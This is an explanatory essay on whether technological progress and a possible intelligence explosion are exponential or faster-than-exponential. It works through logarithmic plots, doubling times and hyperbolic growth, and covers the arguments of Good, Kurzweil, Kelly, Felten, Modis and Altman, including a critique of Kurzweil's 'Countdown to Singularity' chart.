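# Exponential Growth or Explosion: What Logarithmic Plots Show About Technological Progress and the Intelligence Explosion

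## Exponential growth, logarithmic axes and the idea of an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines that can design better machines set off rapid, self-feeding growth in machine intelligence. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). AI systems now take some part in AI research. According to the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), their contributions include code for new AI systems, a more efficient way to multiply matrices and better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and Ord uses the term whether people still do almost all of the work or none of it.

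Much of the argument over Good's idea of an intelligence explosion concerns the difference between growth at a steady percentage rate and growth at a rising one. Critics such as the technology writer Kevin Kelly say the explosion is an effect of plotting exponential growth on linear axes. Defenders answer that AI that improves AI adds a feedback term to the growth equation.

### Growth rates, doubling times and axes

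The growth rate of a quantity is its increase per unit of time divided by its current size. A town of 10,000 people that gains 200 in a year grows at 2 percent a year, while a city of a million with the same gain grows at 0.02 percent. Growth is exponential when this rate stays constant. If A is the quantity and k is its growth rate, then dA/dt = kA. The solution is A(t) = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting size. The yearly addition keeps getting larger because it is a fixed share of a growing total, but the quantity is finite at every finite date.

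A quantity that grows at a constant percentage rate always takes the same time to double, about 35 years at 2 percent a year and about 10 years at 7 percent. A quantity whose doubling time is constant is also growing exponentially, so measuring doubling times is a way to test for exponential growth. The doubling time is the time elapsed divided by the number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the final size to the initial size. Something that grows eightfold in six years has doubled three times, so its doubling time is two years. If the next eightfold increase takes only three years, the doubling time has fallen to one year, and growth over the whole nine years was faster than exponential.

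In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2005) illustrates ordinary exponential growth with lily pads on a lake that double in number every few days. For months, the lake's owner sees only small patches. He goes on holiday when the pads cover less than 1 percent of the surface, and returns a few weeks later to find the whole lake overgrown and his fish dead. The pads doubled seven times while he was away, a 128-fold increase, but their growth rate was the same as in the months before.

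On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 2 is the same height as the step from 16 to 32. Because every doubling adds the same height, a quantity with a constant doubling time appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. The line bends upward when the growth rate rises and flattens when it falls. This assumes an ordinary time axis. On a log-log plot, where both axes are logarithmic, power laws such as t² are straight lines and exponentials are curved.

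### An exponential beside a hyperbola

The table shows two quantities that both start at 1. The first is the exponential 2^t, which doubles every year. The second is the hyperbola 1/x, where x is the fraction of a five-year period that remains. It grows without limit as x approaches zero.

| Year | Exponential 2^t | Its doublings since year 0 | Hyperbola 1/(1 − t/5) | Its doublings since year 0 | Time to the hyperbola's next doubling |
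|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 years |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.32 | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.67 | 0.74 | 1.5 years |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.32 | 1 year |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 5 | 2.32 | 6 months |
| 5 | 32 | 5 | infinite | infinite | none |

"Infinite" is shorthand here. Kurzweil points out that the same function, 1/x, never takes an infinite value, because division by zero is undefined, but it passes every finite bound as x approaches zero. Mathematicians call the point x = 0 a singularity of the function. A singularity that falls at a particular date in a growth model is called a finite-time singularity.

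On ordinary axes the two curves look similar. The exponential starts gently and gains half of its final height in the last year. The hyperbola stays near the bottom of the chart for about four years and then steepens toward vertical. Someone who saw either alone, without numbers, could easily describe it as slow growth followed by an explosion.

The resemblance disappears on a logarithmic axis. There the exponential is a straight line that rises by one doubling a year. The hyperbola starts with a much shallower slope and bends upward throughout, gaining 0.32 doublings in the first year, 0.42 in the second, 0.58 in the third and a full doubling in the fourth. Its first doubling takes two and a half years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total time for any number of doublings therefore never exceeds five years, so the hyperbola grows without limit in a finite time.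 The exponential would take a thousand years to double a thousand times.

The hyperbola is smaller than the exponential for nearly the whole period. At year 4 it is 5 and the exponential is 16, and it overtakes only about nine weeks before the end of year 5. Its growth rate moves ahead sooner. The exponential has a constant instantaneous growth rate of 69 percent a year, which compounds to a doubling every twelve months. The hyperbola's rate starts at 20 percent and passes 69 percent midway through the fourth year, when the hyperbola is still less than a third of the exponential's size. The length of the lag depends on the numbers chosen, and an exponential that doubled every four years would trail this hyperbola from the start. But the hyperbola is certain to be ahead at some point before the final date, because its growth rate eventually exceeds any fixed rate. "Explosive" therefore describes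 how the growth rate is changing, and a quantity growing explosively may still be the smaller of the two.

This makes hyperbolic growth hard to detect early. In its first two years the hyperbola grows by 25 percent and then by 33 percent. An observer with rough measurements could draw a straight line through those points on a logarithmic plot and report modest exponential growth.

### Good's argument

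Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is only a few lines long, and Ord and many other writers quote it. The version below adds one step that Good left unstated.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
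4. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, that machine could design one better than itself.
5. The same reasoning applies to the successor and to every machine after it, so machine intelligence would leave human intelligence far behind.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2016) spells out the step about who designed the first machine in *The Singularity*, a paper first published in 2010. He adds that the sequence follows only if each machine does what it can, so a machine that could build a better successor but did not would end it.

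Good's steps establish only that each machine surpasses the last, not how large the gains are or how long they take. Suppose some measure of intelligence went from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 to 1.875, with each gain half the previous one. Every machine would beat its predecessor, but none would ever reach 2. If each machine were instead twice as capable as the last and took a year to design, capability would double every year, like the exponential in the table. If capability still doubled with each machine, but the first design took two and a half years and each later one took half as long as the one before, capability would pass every bound by year 5, as the hyperbola does. Good's steps are compatible with all three outcomes, so they do not establish that there would be an "explosion".

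In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) expected minds greater than human to create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". He loosely called the result an "exponential runaway". If the proportional gains stay equal while the intervals between them shrink, the growth rate rises and the curve becomes steeper than any exponential fitted to its beginning. Chalmers, by contrast, treats increasing speed as a separate idea, a "speed explosion", which may or may not accompany an intelligence explosion.

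Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and nobody did. This suggests that he underestimated the difficulty of building the first machine. It doesn't weaken his argument about what would follow, because none of the premises includes a date.

### What "singularity" and "explosion" mean

Writers often call Good's process "the singularity", a word that has caused much confusion. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2010) collected nine meanings from the literature, among them accelerating change, the emergence of superintelligence and a shift to new forms of organisation. He complained that the term led people to assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and so to dismiss it as unphysical. Three uses matter most for a dispute about curves.

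In mathematics, a singularity of the kind in the table is a point at which a quantity grows without bound. It is a property of an equation, and one can check for it by calculation.

Vinge used the word "singularity" for a limit to prediction. Once greater-than-human intelligence exists, he argued, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and he described science-fiction writers who already felt "an opaque wall across the future". He compared the change to the rise of humankind, which no earlier animal could have foreseen. Good had touched on the same idea when he wrote, of the machines that ultraintelligent machines would design, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Forecasts would fail just as badly if machine intelligence rose well past the human level and then stopped, so the argument doesn't require any quantity to become infinite.

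Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean a period of transformative change, in which technology moves so fast that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". He describes it as the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth, but says the curve has no mathematical break: "the growth rates remain finite, although extraordinarily large". The rupture exists for humans whose own intelligence has not kept up. This use of the term is the most exposed to an objection from logarithmic axes, because an exponential has a constant slope on such an axis and therefore no nearly vertical phase. However, Kurzweil also claims "a second level of exponential growth" for information technologies, in which the growth rate itself increases exponentially because cheaper computing attracts more money to research. That growth would bend upward on a logarithmic scale but remain finite at every date.

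"Explosion" is ambiguous in a similar way, and its two meanings are easy to confuse because both appear in the same debate. It can mean a finite-time singularity, in which a quantity approaches infinity at a particular date. It can also mean superexponential growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. A finite-time singularity requires a rising growth rate, but a growth rate can keep rising without producing a singularity. Ord argues that common models of self-improvement conflate the two, and he reserves the term "singular growth" for curves that approach infinity at a finite date. His definition of superexponential growth requires the rate to eventually exceed every fixed level. A rate that rose gradually from 20 percent a year and settled just below 30 percent would bend the line on a logarithmic chart for a while, but it would not meet his definition.

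Hardly anyone defends a literal infinity. Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field expects one, and Sandberg says the same of "infinite progress", the last of his nine meanings. Some economists have ruled out any growth model that yields infinite knowledge in finite time. Sandberg objects that this is too strict. A hyperbola may accurately describe a long stretch of real growth, then stop applying before the date at which it reaches infinity because of some limit it neglects. An exponential similarly describes the early growth of a population that later runs short of room. Ord adds that a hyperbola that holds only for a short time could still cover an enormous range of capabilities, since so much of its rise comes late.

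The impossibility of an infinite machine is a weak reason to reject an intelligence explosion. Chalmers takes the core sense of "singularity" to be Good's recursive process, whether or not it diverges to infinity. In his later reply to critics, *The singularity: A reply to commentators* (2012), he defines an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase to far beyond human levels, as each generation of systems creates more intelligent ones. This definition does not specify a growth curve, so even exponential growth would satisfy it if the doubling time were short enough. A straight line on a logarithmic chart can therefore refute the claim that growth is accelerating in proportional terms, but it does not show that human-level intelligence is far off.

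## The argument that an exponential curve contains no explosion

Some sceptics of the intelligence explosion argue from the shape of the exponential curve alone, in the following steps.

1. Technological progress is exponential.
2. An exponential curve has no special point and is finite at every date.
3. An explosion requires a special point on the curve or an infinite value.
4. Technological progress therefore contains no explosion.

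If the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The premise about exponential curves has a short mathematical proof. The premise about technological progress is empirical, and the premise about explosions depends on what people mean by "explosion".

### Why an exponential has no special point

If A(t) = A₀e^(kt), then the value s years later is A(t + s) = A₀e^(k(t + s)) = e^(ks) × A(t). The factor e^(ks) doesn't depend on t, so a shift in time has the same effect as multiplying every value by a fixed number. If a quantity doubles every two years, its curve over the next ten years will have the same shape as its curve over the last ten, but will be 32 times as tall. The two curves would look identical if each were scaled to fill the same frame and the vertical axis had no numbers.

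An exponential curve has no corner that can be identified from its shape. The stretch that starts s years later has the same shape, so if the curve had a corner, it would have another one s years later. Since s can be any number, every point would be a corner, and none would stand out from the rest. On a logarithmic axis, the curve is a straight line, which looks the same when it slides along itself. Exponentials are the only continuous growth curves that have the same shape from every starting point. A hyperbola does not, because its doubling time keeps shrinking.

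The curve is finite at every date because the time it takes to reach a height H increases without limit as H does. Setting A(t) = H and solving for t gives t = ln(H/A₀)/k. With a doubling time of two years, k is about 0.35 a year, so a thousandfold increase takes about 20 years, a millionfold increase about 40 and a billionfold increase about 60. Growth by a factor of 10^100 takes about 664 years.

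### The missing knee

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil described exponential growth as almost unnoticeable at first and explosive beyond "the knee of the curve". Readers were objecting that an exponential has no knee as early as September 2005, the month the book came out. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2006) drew the same exponential four times in *The Singularity Myth*, expanding the vertical scale each time. The apparent knee moved from time 70 in the first drawing to time 7 in the last.

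The knee nearly always seems recent because the latest growth takes up most of the chart's height. If a quantity doubles every two years, it doubles five times in the last decade of the chart, so it began that decade at 1/32 of its final value, or about 3 percent. The last decade therefore accounts for about 97 percent of the chart's height, whether the chart ends in 1950, 2026 or 2100.

One can define the knee precisely as the point where the drawn line bends most sharply. On a square chart whose top edge is at the final value, the knee is where the line climbs at about 35 degrees. The table gives the knee's position for charts covering different lengths of time, again with a two-year doubling time.

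| Years on the chart | Doublings on the chart | Knee, in years before the end | Angle of the line at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 4.6 | 74° |
| 20 | 10 | 6.6 | 82° |
| 30 | 15 | 7.8 | 85° |
| 60 | 30 | 9.8 | 87° |

On each of these charts, the knee falls within the last ten years shown, whatever year the chart ends. A 60-year chart ending in 1950 would have its knee in 1940, and one ending in 2026 would have it in 2016. Both knees would disappear if the vertical axis were logarithmic.

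### Kelly's essay and Winston's redrawn charts

Kelly made the argument at length in 2006 in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium as part of an online book he was then writing. He reasoned that if the singularity is the nearly vertical stretch of an exponential on ordinary axes, it will appear at whatever date the chart ends. People at any time in the past could have drawn the same picture and concluded that the singularity was about to arrive. He called it "a phantom" that appears whenever someone looks back along an exponential. The essay also argues from a chart by Kurzweil with a logarithmic time axis, which raises different problems.

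Kelly later added a set of drawings by Philip Winston, from a post called *The Singularity is Always Steep*. In the first, the curve of progress looks vertical 30 years ahead. Winston then extended the same curve by ten years. The part that had looked vertical now lay at the bottom of the chart, and a new part looked vertical at the right. Each further ten-year extension had the same effect. With a two-year doubling time, the original end point would fall to 1/32 of the chart's height after the first extension and to less than a thousandth after the second. In Winston's last drawing, which has a logarithmic vertical axis, no part of the curve looks vertical.

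Kelly writes that the curve has an "infinite slope" at any end point one cares to choose, but the slope there is finite. It equals the growth rate k times the current height, so a quantity with a two-year doubling time is rising at about 35 percent of its height per year at every point on the curve, including the end. The curve looks vertical there because the chart covers so much time. On a square chart, the slope of the drawn line at the right edge is 0.69 times the number of doublings shown. Fifteen doublings give a slope of about 10, or an angle of 85 degrees, and the angle stays below 90 degrees for any finite number of doublings.

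The correction helps Kelly's case. If the slope were infinite at the end point, the curve would have a real mathematical singularity there, not the phantom he describes. Since the slope is finite, the curve looks steep because of how the plot is framed, as he maintained. The drawings show that nobody can find a singularity by looking for the place where an exponential turns upward on ordinary axes, but they do not rule out important events along the way.

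### Growth at 1 percent and at 60 percent

The computer scientist Ed Felten came to a similar conclusion without charts. In January 2018 he began a series of posts on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy with *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. He said he knew of no theoretical reason to expect a literal singularity. But exponential growth is common and needs no special explanation. A bank account that pays 1 percent interest grows exponentially, doubling about every 70 years. In the next post, Felten wrote that such an account would never give him a "wealth explosion" that suddenly made him unimaginably rich.

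The savings account shows that exponential growth can be slow, but the account is dull because of its low interest rate. At 1 percent a year, $1,000 takes 694 years to become $1 million. At 60 percent a year, the rate that Felten gives for computing power under Moore's law, it takes less than 15 years. The two curves have the same shape, and over a long enough period the account's growth looks just as dramatic as computing's. On a square chart covering a thousand years, the account's line would end at an angle of 84 degrees. We therefore can't infer from the absence of a special point how much an exponential will change within a human lifetime.

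Felten recognized this and also addressed the fast case. He wrote that computing power had grown about ten-billion-fold over several decades, which was "a big deal" but had not fundamentally changed human existence. He explained that people don't value computing for its own sake but have to turn it into things such as better health, and that each doubling of computing power brings only a modest improvement. As evidence, he cited computer chess, where ratings rose roughly in a straight line while computing grew exponentially. This objection is more serious than the savings account example, but it now concerns the link between an exponentially growing quantity and the effects people care about, rather than the shape of the exponential. That link could be weak at one level of the quantity and strong at another.

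### Kurzweil's reply

In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) mainly argued that smooth growth becomes "explosive" in its effects once it reaches levels high enough to transform the world. He accepted most of Kelly's mathematics, agreeing that an exponential is smooth and "looks the same everywhere". He repeated that he had not meant a point of infinite growth, and compared the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can't easily see, and where densities are large but not infinite.

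His example was the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. When it grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, 40,000 and then 80,000, doubling each year, only a few thousand scientists took any interest. Ten years later, the network grew from 10 million nodes to 20 million, 40 million and then 80 million, and this growth changed daily life. The figures are round but consistent, since ten years of annual doubling multiplies 10,000 by 1,024, which gives about 10 million. Both periods contain three doublings in three years, so they look the same on a logarithmic plot.

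A weakness of Kurzweil's reply is that "transformative" depends on who is judging. Modis had noticed the same problem with the knee. He wrote that if it means anything, it means the level most observers would call high, and he considered this a source of bias. People in every period may think that things became extraordinary with their own technology. Someone in 1900 could have said this about the telegraph. A defender of Kurzweil therefore needs a level that doesn't depend on the observer.

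### Crossing a fixed yardstick

Human ability can serve as such a level. Suppose H is a skilled person's performance on some task and A(t) is the best machine's performance, measured on the same scale. If A grows exponentially at rate k from a starting value A₀ below H, it crosses H at t = ln(H/A₀)/k. On a chart, H is a horizontal line, and the curve meets it on the same date whether the vertical axis is ordinary or logarithmic. Changing the axis changes only how steep the curve looks at the crossing. The growth of the lily pads in Kurzweil's lake had no special point either, but the lake had a fixed area, so they covered it on a particular day.

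Vinge's 1993 forecast was stated in these terms: he expected the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The forecast could prove early, late or wrong altogether, but redrawing a chart could not refute it. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) likewise defines the hypothesis without mentioning infinity, as the claim that AI systems able to improve themselves will soon surpass an ordinary person's intelligence by several factors of ten. He rejects it because he finds its assumptions about growth undersupported. Examining those assumptions one by one is slower than pointing at the shape of an exponential, but it addresses what the defenders claim.

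Even a rough estimate of a threshold can give a usable date. In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil put the computing power needed to reproduce the functions of the human brain at between 10^14 and 10^16 calculations per second. Exponential growth covers that hundredfold range in fewer than seven doublings, so with a two-year doubling time, the uncertainty moves the date when hardware reaches the threshold by about 13 years. Kurzweil stressed that these figures covered hardware only, and he argued separately that software would be ready in time. If the software came late, the hardware could reach the threshold on schedule without producing a human-level machine.

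A harder problem is that human ability is not one quantity. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney object that there is "no single ladder" that people and machines are both climbing. AI already far exceeds people at some tasks, they say, and is hopeless at others that any child can manage. If so, there are many crossing dates instead of one. If the thresholds for different tasks differed by a factor of a thousand on some common measure, a two-year doubling time would spread the crossings across 20 years. A common measure may not exist at all, in which case each task needs its own curve. The phrase "the date on which machines overtake people" is therefore vague, but particular tasks can still have crossing dates. Machine design is the task that matters for Good's argument, because progress there could affect progress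 everywhere else.

### Does an explosion need a special point?

The premise that an explosion requires a special point or an infinite value looks doubtful, because ordinary explosions, such as those of dynamite, involve no infinite value. Modis himself observes that a real explosion has a beginning, a mature phase and an end, and that a steep S-shaped curve describes it better than an exponential does.

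The demand for a special point is ambiguous. It may mean a point that can be found from the shape of the curve alone. An exponential has none, but the Arpanet example suggests that growth can transform the world without one. It may also mean a point that is special because of something outside the curve, such as the size of a lake or the ability of a human engineer. Most people would agree that an explosion needs one of these, but exponentials have many, and the proof about shifting and rescaling does not rule them out. The argument seems strong because it proves that the shape contains no special point and then concludes that there is no special point of any kind.

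One of Kelly's own examples supports Kurzweil on this point. Kelly wrote that language and writing were singularities "of sorts", but that people acquired them so gradually that nobody could have noticed the change from inside. On this view, a transition can be continuous and still divide history in two. When Kelly republished the argument online in 2026, twenty years later, a reader objected that the singularity had never been about rates. The reader cared instead about the sudden reorganisation that can occur while the underlying quantity changes smoothly, as in a phase transition. In a reply that is evidently his, Kelly conceded that the older idea of a singularity "was not about exponentials", admitted that he had conflated it with the intelligence explosion, and allowed that a phase transition could come "any day now".

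The argument does succeed against the idea of a sudden jump in capability. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, summarises the process in Vinge's fiction as one in which AI becomes "godlike nearly instantaneously" after it passes a threshold of capability. A quantity with a constant two-year doubling time cannot do that, because it grows by 41 percent a year both before and after any threshold. Anyone who expects a sudden jump has to explain why the doubling time would fall sharply, and a chart of steady exponential growth gives no reason to think it would.

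### Altman's smooth singularity

Kelly considered the singularity meaningless because a smooth exponential has no special point. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, accepts the smooth exponential but draws the opposite conclusion. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that the singularity "happens bit by bit". He argued that living through the change will feel manageable because people get used to each new wonder. Exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", he wrote, "but it's one smooth curve".

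Altman describes the view from the curve correctly. With a two-year doubling time, the level ten years ahead is always 32 times the present one, and the level ten years back is always 1/32 of it. But this was as true of computing in 1980 as in 2025, so it cannot be evidence that any particular date is special. Any reason to think the takeoff has started must lie in what AI systems can now do. Altman does offer such reasons, citing systems that are smarter than people in many ways and scientists who say they are two or three times as productive as before.

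The essay also contains a claim that doesn't fit a single exponential. Altman expects that the rate of progress "will keep accelerating", and he calls the use of AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He says that if AI let researchers do a decade's work in a year, progress would obviously be quite different. The difference would show on a logarithmic plot. Suppose capability had been doubling every two years, so a decade of research brought five doublings. Five doublings in one year would cut the doubling time to about ten weeks and make the line ten times as steep. The curve could still be smooth, with no corner, but its growth rate would have risen, so it would no longer be exponential.

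Altman went further in July 2026, when he said on the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he again described AI as advancing along an exponential curve with no single tipping point, but added that this was a decisive period in which the curve "can go one way or another". An exponential with a fixed growth rate can go only one way, so if the present is decisive, it is because choices and events could alter the growth rate or its consequences.

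Journalists disagreed about what Altman meant. Max Zahn, in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), took the remark to mean that AI could now improve itself. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained* (2026), read it as a claim about a word, not about a new capability. He noted that Altman's essay had distinguished present systems from an AI that updates its own code with complete autonomy. Brian Jackson, an analyst interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, asked instead whether AI was setting its own goals and sustaining itself, and said it was not. These questions are about what machines can do, and a person could answer any of them without deciding whether the curve is exponential.

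### The claim that progress is exponential

The argument depends mainly on the premise that technological progress is exponential, which is easy to overlook because both sides tend to accept it. To test whether past progress was exponential, one has to choose a quantity, measure its doubling times and see whether they stay constant. Predicting that progress will remain exponential also requires assuming that whatever kept the doubling time constant will continue to do so. A straight line on a logarithmic chart can support the claim about the past but cannot establish the one about the future, because curves that agree closely up to the present can diverge afterwards.

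Growth can depart from an exponential by slowing down. Modis holds that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential, and that all natural growth follows the logistic function, an S-shaped curve with a ceiling. If the ceiling is K and the starting rate is k, the relative growth rate at size A is k(1 − A/K). At 1 percent of the ceiling, the rate is 99 percent of its starting value, and at 10 percent of the ceiling it is 90 percent. Ordinary measurement errors could easily hide such a small decline. At half the ceiling, the rate has halved and the line on a logarithmic chart is visibly flattening. This midpoint is also where the yearly gain is largest. So if Modis is right, technological progress is not exponential, and its curve contains a real landmark, the midpoint, after which yearly gains shrink.

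Modis tried to estimate the height of the ceiling from past cases by asking how high the curve stood, as a percentage of its ceiling, when people first noticed an explosion. World population, with a ceiling that he put at 9 billion, stood at 28 percent if the explosion began around 1950 and 8 percent if it began in the seventeenth century. The figure was 10 percent for American oil production and about 3 percent for Moore's law. He concluded that the ceiling is always less than 100 times as high as the knee. But he had already argued that the position of the knee depends on the observer, and his own two figures for population differ by a factor of more than three, so his rule is no more objective than the choice of knee. Kurzweil dealt with the same issue less formally, telling Kelly that one may extend a straight line only if new technologies are available to continue the trend and will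 not themselves reach their limits.

The curves can also separate because growth speeds up. Good's process is a reason to expect that the growth rate of machine intelligence might rise. Someone who replies that progress is exponential and will stay so is assuming that the rate will not rise. That may be true, but it is the point in dispute, and no property of exponential curves can settle it. While machines did little of the design work, any effect they had on the growth rate would have been small, so the record would have looked exponential whether or not Good's process can raise the rate.

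Felten's posts show how easy it is to make the assumption. In the first he argued that a literal singularity is implausible, and added that virtually nothing in nature or human society grows faster than exponentially. He opened the second by treating faster-than-exponential growth as "ruled out", which left exponential growth as the obvious hypothesis. But a growth rate can keep rising without becoming infinite, so ruling out faster-than-exponential growth depends entirely on his claim about nature and human society. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disputed that claim in a comment under the first post, citing human population, whose growth rate had climbed from about 0.001 percent a year to 1 percent. Christiano agreed that growth rates can't rise forever. He thought the question was whether they could still reach 10 or 100 percent a year.

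Small differences in the growth rate have large effects on dates. If a machine needs a millionfold improvement to reach some benchmark, it will take 40 years with a doubling time of two years, 30 years with 18 months and 60 years with three years. If the doubling time began at two years and shrank by a tenth with each doubling, the same improvement would take about 18 years. All four paths are smooth, and none has a knee. Choosing between them requires doubling times from the historical record and a reason to think they will hold. Kelly took his evidence from Kurzweil's charts, which he said "correctly demonstrate" exponential growth back to the beginning of the cosmos. But the chart he reproduced has a logarithmic time axis, so a straight line on it is not an exponential.

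## The chart that counts time back from the present

Kelly's evidence that growth has always been exponential was a chart titled "Countdown to Singularity", which Kurzweil printed in *The Singularity Is Near*. It has about twenty points, one for each major event from the origin of life to the personal computer. A point's horizontal position shows how many years ago the event happened, and its height shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic and cover about nine powers of ten. The origin of life is at the top left, two billion years before the first complex cells. The personal computer is at the bottom right, fourteen years before the World Wide Web. The points between them lie close to a straight line. Kurzweil took this as a sign of continual acceleration, with biological evolution leading directly to human technology.

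### What a straight line means on these axes

Let x be the time between an event and the reference date from which the chart counts back, and let y be the wait until the next event. A straight line of slope 1 on a log-log plot means log y = log x + log c, or y = cx. Every wait is the same fraction c of the time remaining before the reference date. If c is one half and the first event comes 1,000 years before that date, the next three come 500, 250 and 125 years before it. The remaining time shrinks but never reaches zero, so infinitely many events would take place before the reference date. The pace, in events per year, is 1/y = 1/(cx), which is hyperbolic growth with a finite-time singularity at the reference date.

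If the pace of major events had grown exponentially, the waits between them would instead form a curve on log-log axes, almost level at the recent end and nearly vertical at the other. Suppose major events now come every 10 years and their pace has doubled every 1,000 years. The wait would have been 20 years a thousand years ago and about 10,000 years ten thousand years ago. A hundred thousand years ago it would have been far longer than the age of the universe.

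No exponential curve comes close to fitting Kurzweil's points. The wait between major events fell from two billion years to 14 years over about four billion years. If that fall had been exponential, the wait would have halved about every 150 million years, 27 times in all, and major events would already have been coming every 19 years when the dinosaurs died out. Kurzweil's book also plots the same data with an ordinary time axis and a logarithmic scale for the waits. An exponential pace would give a straight line on that chart, but the points drop steeply at the right-hand edge, where nearly all the events are crowded together.

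Kelly was therefore mistaken when he described the chart in *The Technium* as showing an "exponential rate" of major events. He thought that exponentials are straight on log-log axes. Kurzweil made it easy to make the same mistake by writing that order and complexity are "growing exponentially" in these charts. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, found it odd that Kurzweil explains the function 1/x just a few pages after printing data that follow it.

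The error undermines Kelly's argument, because a hyperbola, unlike an exponential, does not look the same from every starting point.

### Drum's extension

Kevin Drum, a blogger for the *Washington Monthly*, largely agreed with Kurzweil about machine intelligence. But in September 2005 he complained that the Countdown chart "cheats" by stopping about 30 years before the present. He continued the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should now be about a week apart. The equation gives roughly the same result. If every wait is half the time remaining, an event one month before the reference date is followed by the next one two weeks later. The same line implies eight major events between the personal computer and August 2005, the Web and seven others.

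The chart had a legitimate reason to stop where it did, since an event has a height only once its successor has happened, and the Web did not yet have one. Drum's question still needed an answer, because if the trend had continued, the other seven events should have happened too.

Kurzweil replied by email that a log-log plot "cannot go into the future because that is the nature of the ...". In his 2006 response to Kelly, he called extending the chart "utterly invalid". He said the chart showed only that acceleration had happened in the past. For forecasts, he recommended an ordinary time axis, which he had used elsewhere in the book to plot how long inventions such as the telephone took to reach mass use.

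He is right that a logarithmic time axis cannot show the future. It cannot show even the reference date, because zero has no logarithm. But Drum stopped a month short of that date, and y = cx gives a definite wait for every positive x. A better reason to distrust Drum's extension is that the recent end of the line depends heavily on the choice of reference date. If events were converging on 2045, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, and each wait was half the time remaining, the wait after an event in 2005 would be 20 years.

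### Does the line always point to "now"?

Kelly concluded from Drum's drawing that any log-log graph of a function shows a singularity at time zero, "that is, now". He argued that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800. The general claim is false, because events that come once a century are always 100 years apart and so form a level line with no singularity.

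The table uses four made-up milestones, in the years 1000, 1500, 1750 and 1875, to test the claim about Franklin. It gives the wait between each milestone and the next as a fraction of the time remaining before each of three possible reference dates.

| Milestone | Wait until the next | Fraction, counted back from 1900 | From 2000 | From 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 500 years | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
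| 1500 | 250 years | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 1750 | 125 years | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The fractions are equal only when the count starts from 2000, so only that date gives a straight line of slope 1. The recent end of the line flattens if the count starts from 1900 and steepens if it starts from 2100. A fixed list of events can therefore show that a reference date is wrong.

The test is weaker with real events. Modis grouped the events from many published lists into 28 clusters, which he called canonical milestones, and Kurzweil plotted those as well. Counting back from 2000, the gap between the Renaissance and the Industrial Revolution is 0.58 of the time from the Renaissance to 2000. Counting back from 1800 raises that fraction to 0.93. But the same change moves the fraction for the invention of agriculture only from 0.55 to 0.56, and it affects older events even less. On a chart that covers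 nine powers of ten, the Renaissance point would be off the line by about 2 percent of the chart's height. Franklin's chart would have looked nearly straight, as Kelly supposed, though careful measurement would have given Franklin some reason to doubt the date.

Franklin would also have made his own list of events, and a list made anew at each date cannot test anything. Suppose people in every period remember three great events from between 10 and 100 years ago, three from between 100 and 1,000 years ago, and so on. If the events are evenly spaced on the logarithmic axis, the wait from each event to the next is 0.54 of the time from that event to the present. The line then has a slope of 1 and points to the present, whatever the year. Kelly's criticism is valid for a chart made this way.

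### Who chooses the events

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suspected that such lists are made in a similar way. He noted that the pace of notable events seems to approach a singularity in the twenty-first century, but warned that differences in how people remember recent and distant events could make the pace appear to accelerate when it doesn't. The last century seems full of turning points partly because people know it well, while an equally busy century in the Bronze Age might get a single entry.

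The biologist PZ Myers objected that many of the early evolutionary events were arbitrary choices. Several of Kurzweil's points mark the origins of primates, the ape superfamily, the hominid family, the genus *Homo* and *Homo sapiens*. Each of these groups contains the next, so their order is guaranteed, and they all lie on the branch of the tree of life that leads to humans. A list of the main events in beetle ancestry would have different dates.

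To answer the charge of selection, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists from sources such as the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points form a thicker band but follow the same diagonal. This is good evidence that the line doesn't depend on Kurzweil's taste. It is weaker evidence against Schmidhuber's suspicion, because combining lists reduces errors that differ between authors but preserves a bias they all share. The lists also aren't fully independent, since two are by Modis, who compiled his from other people's lists.

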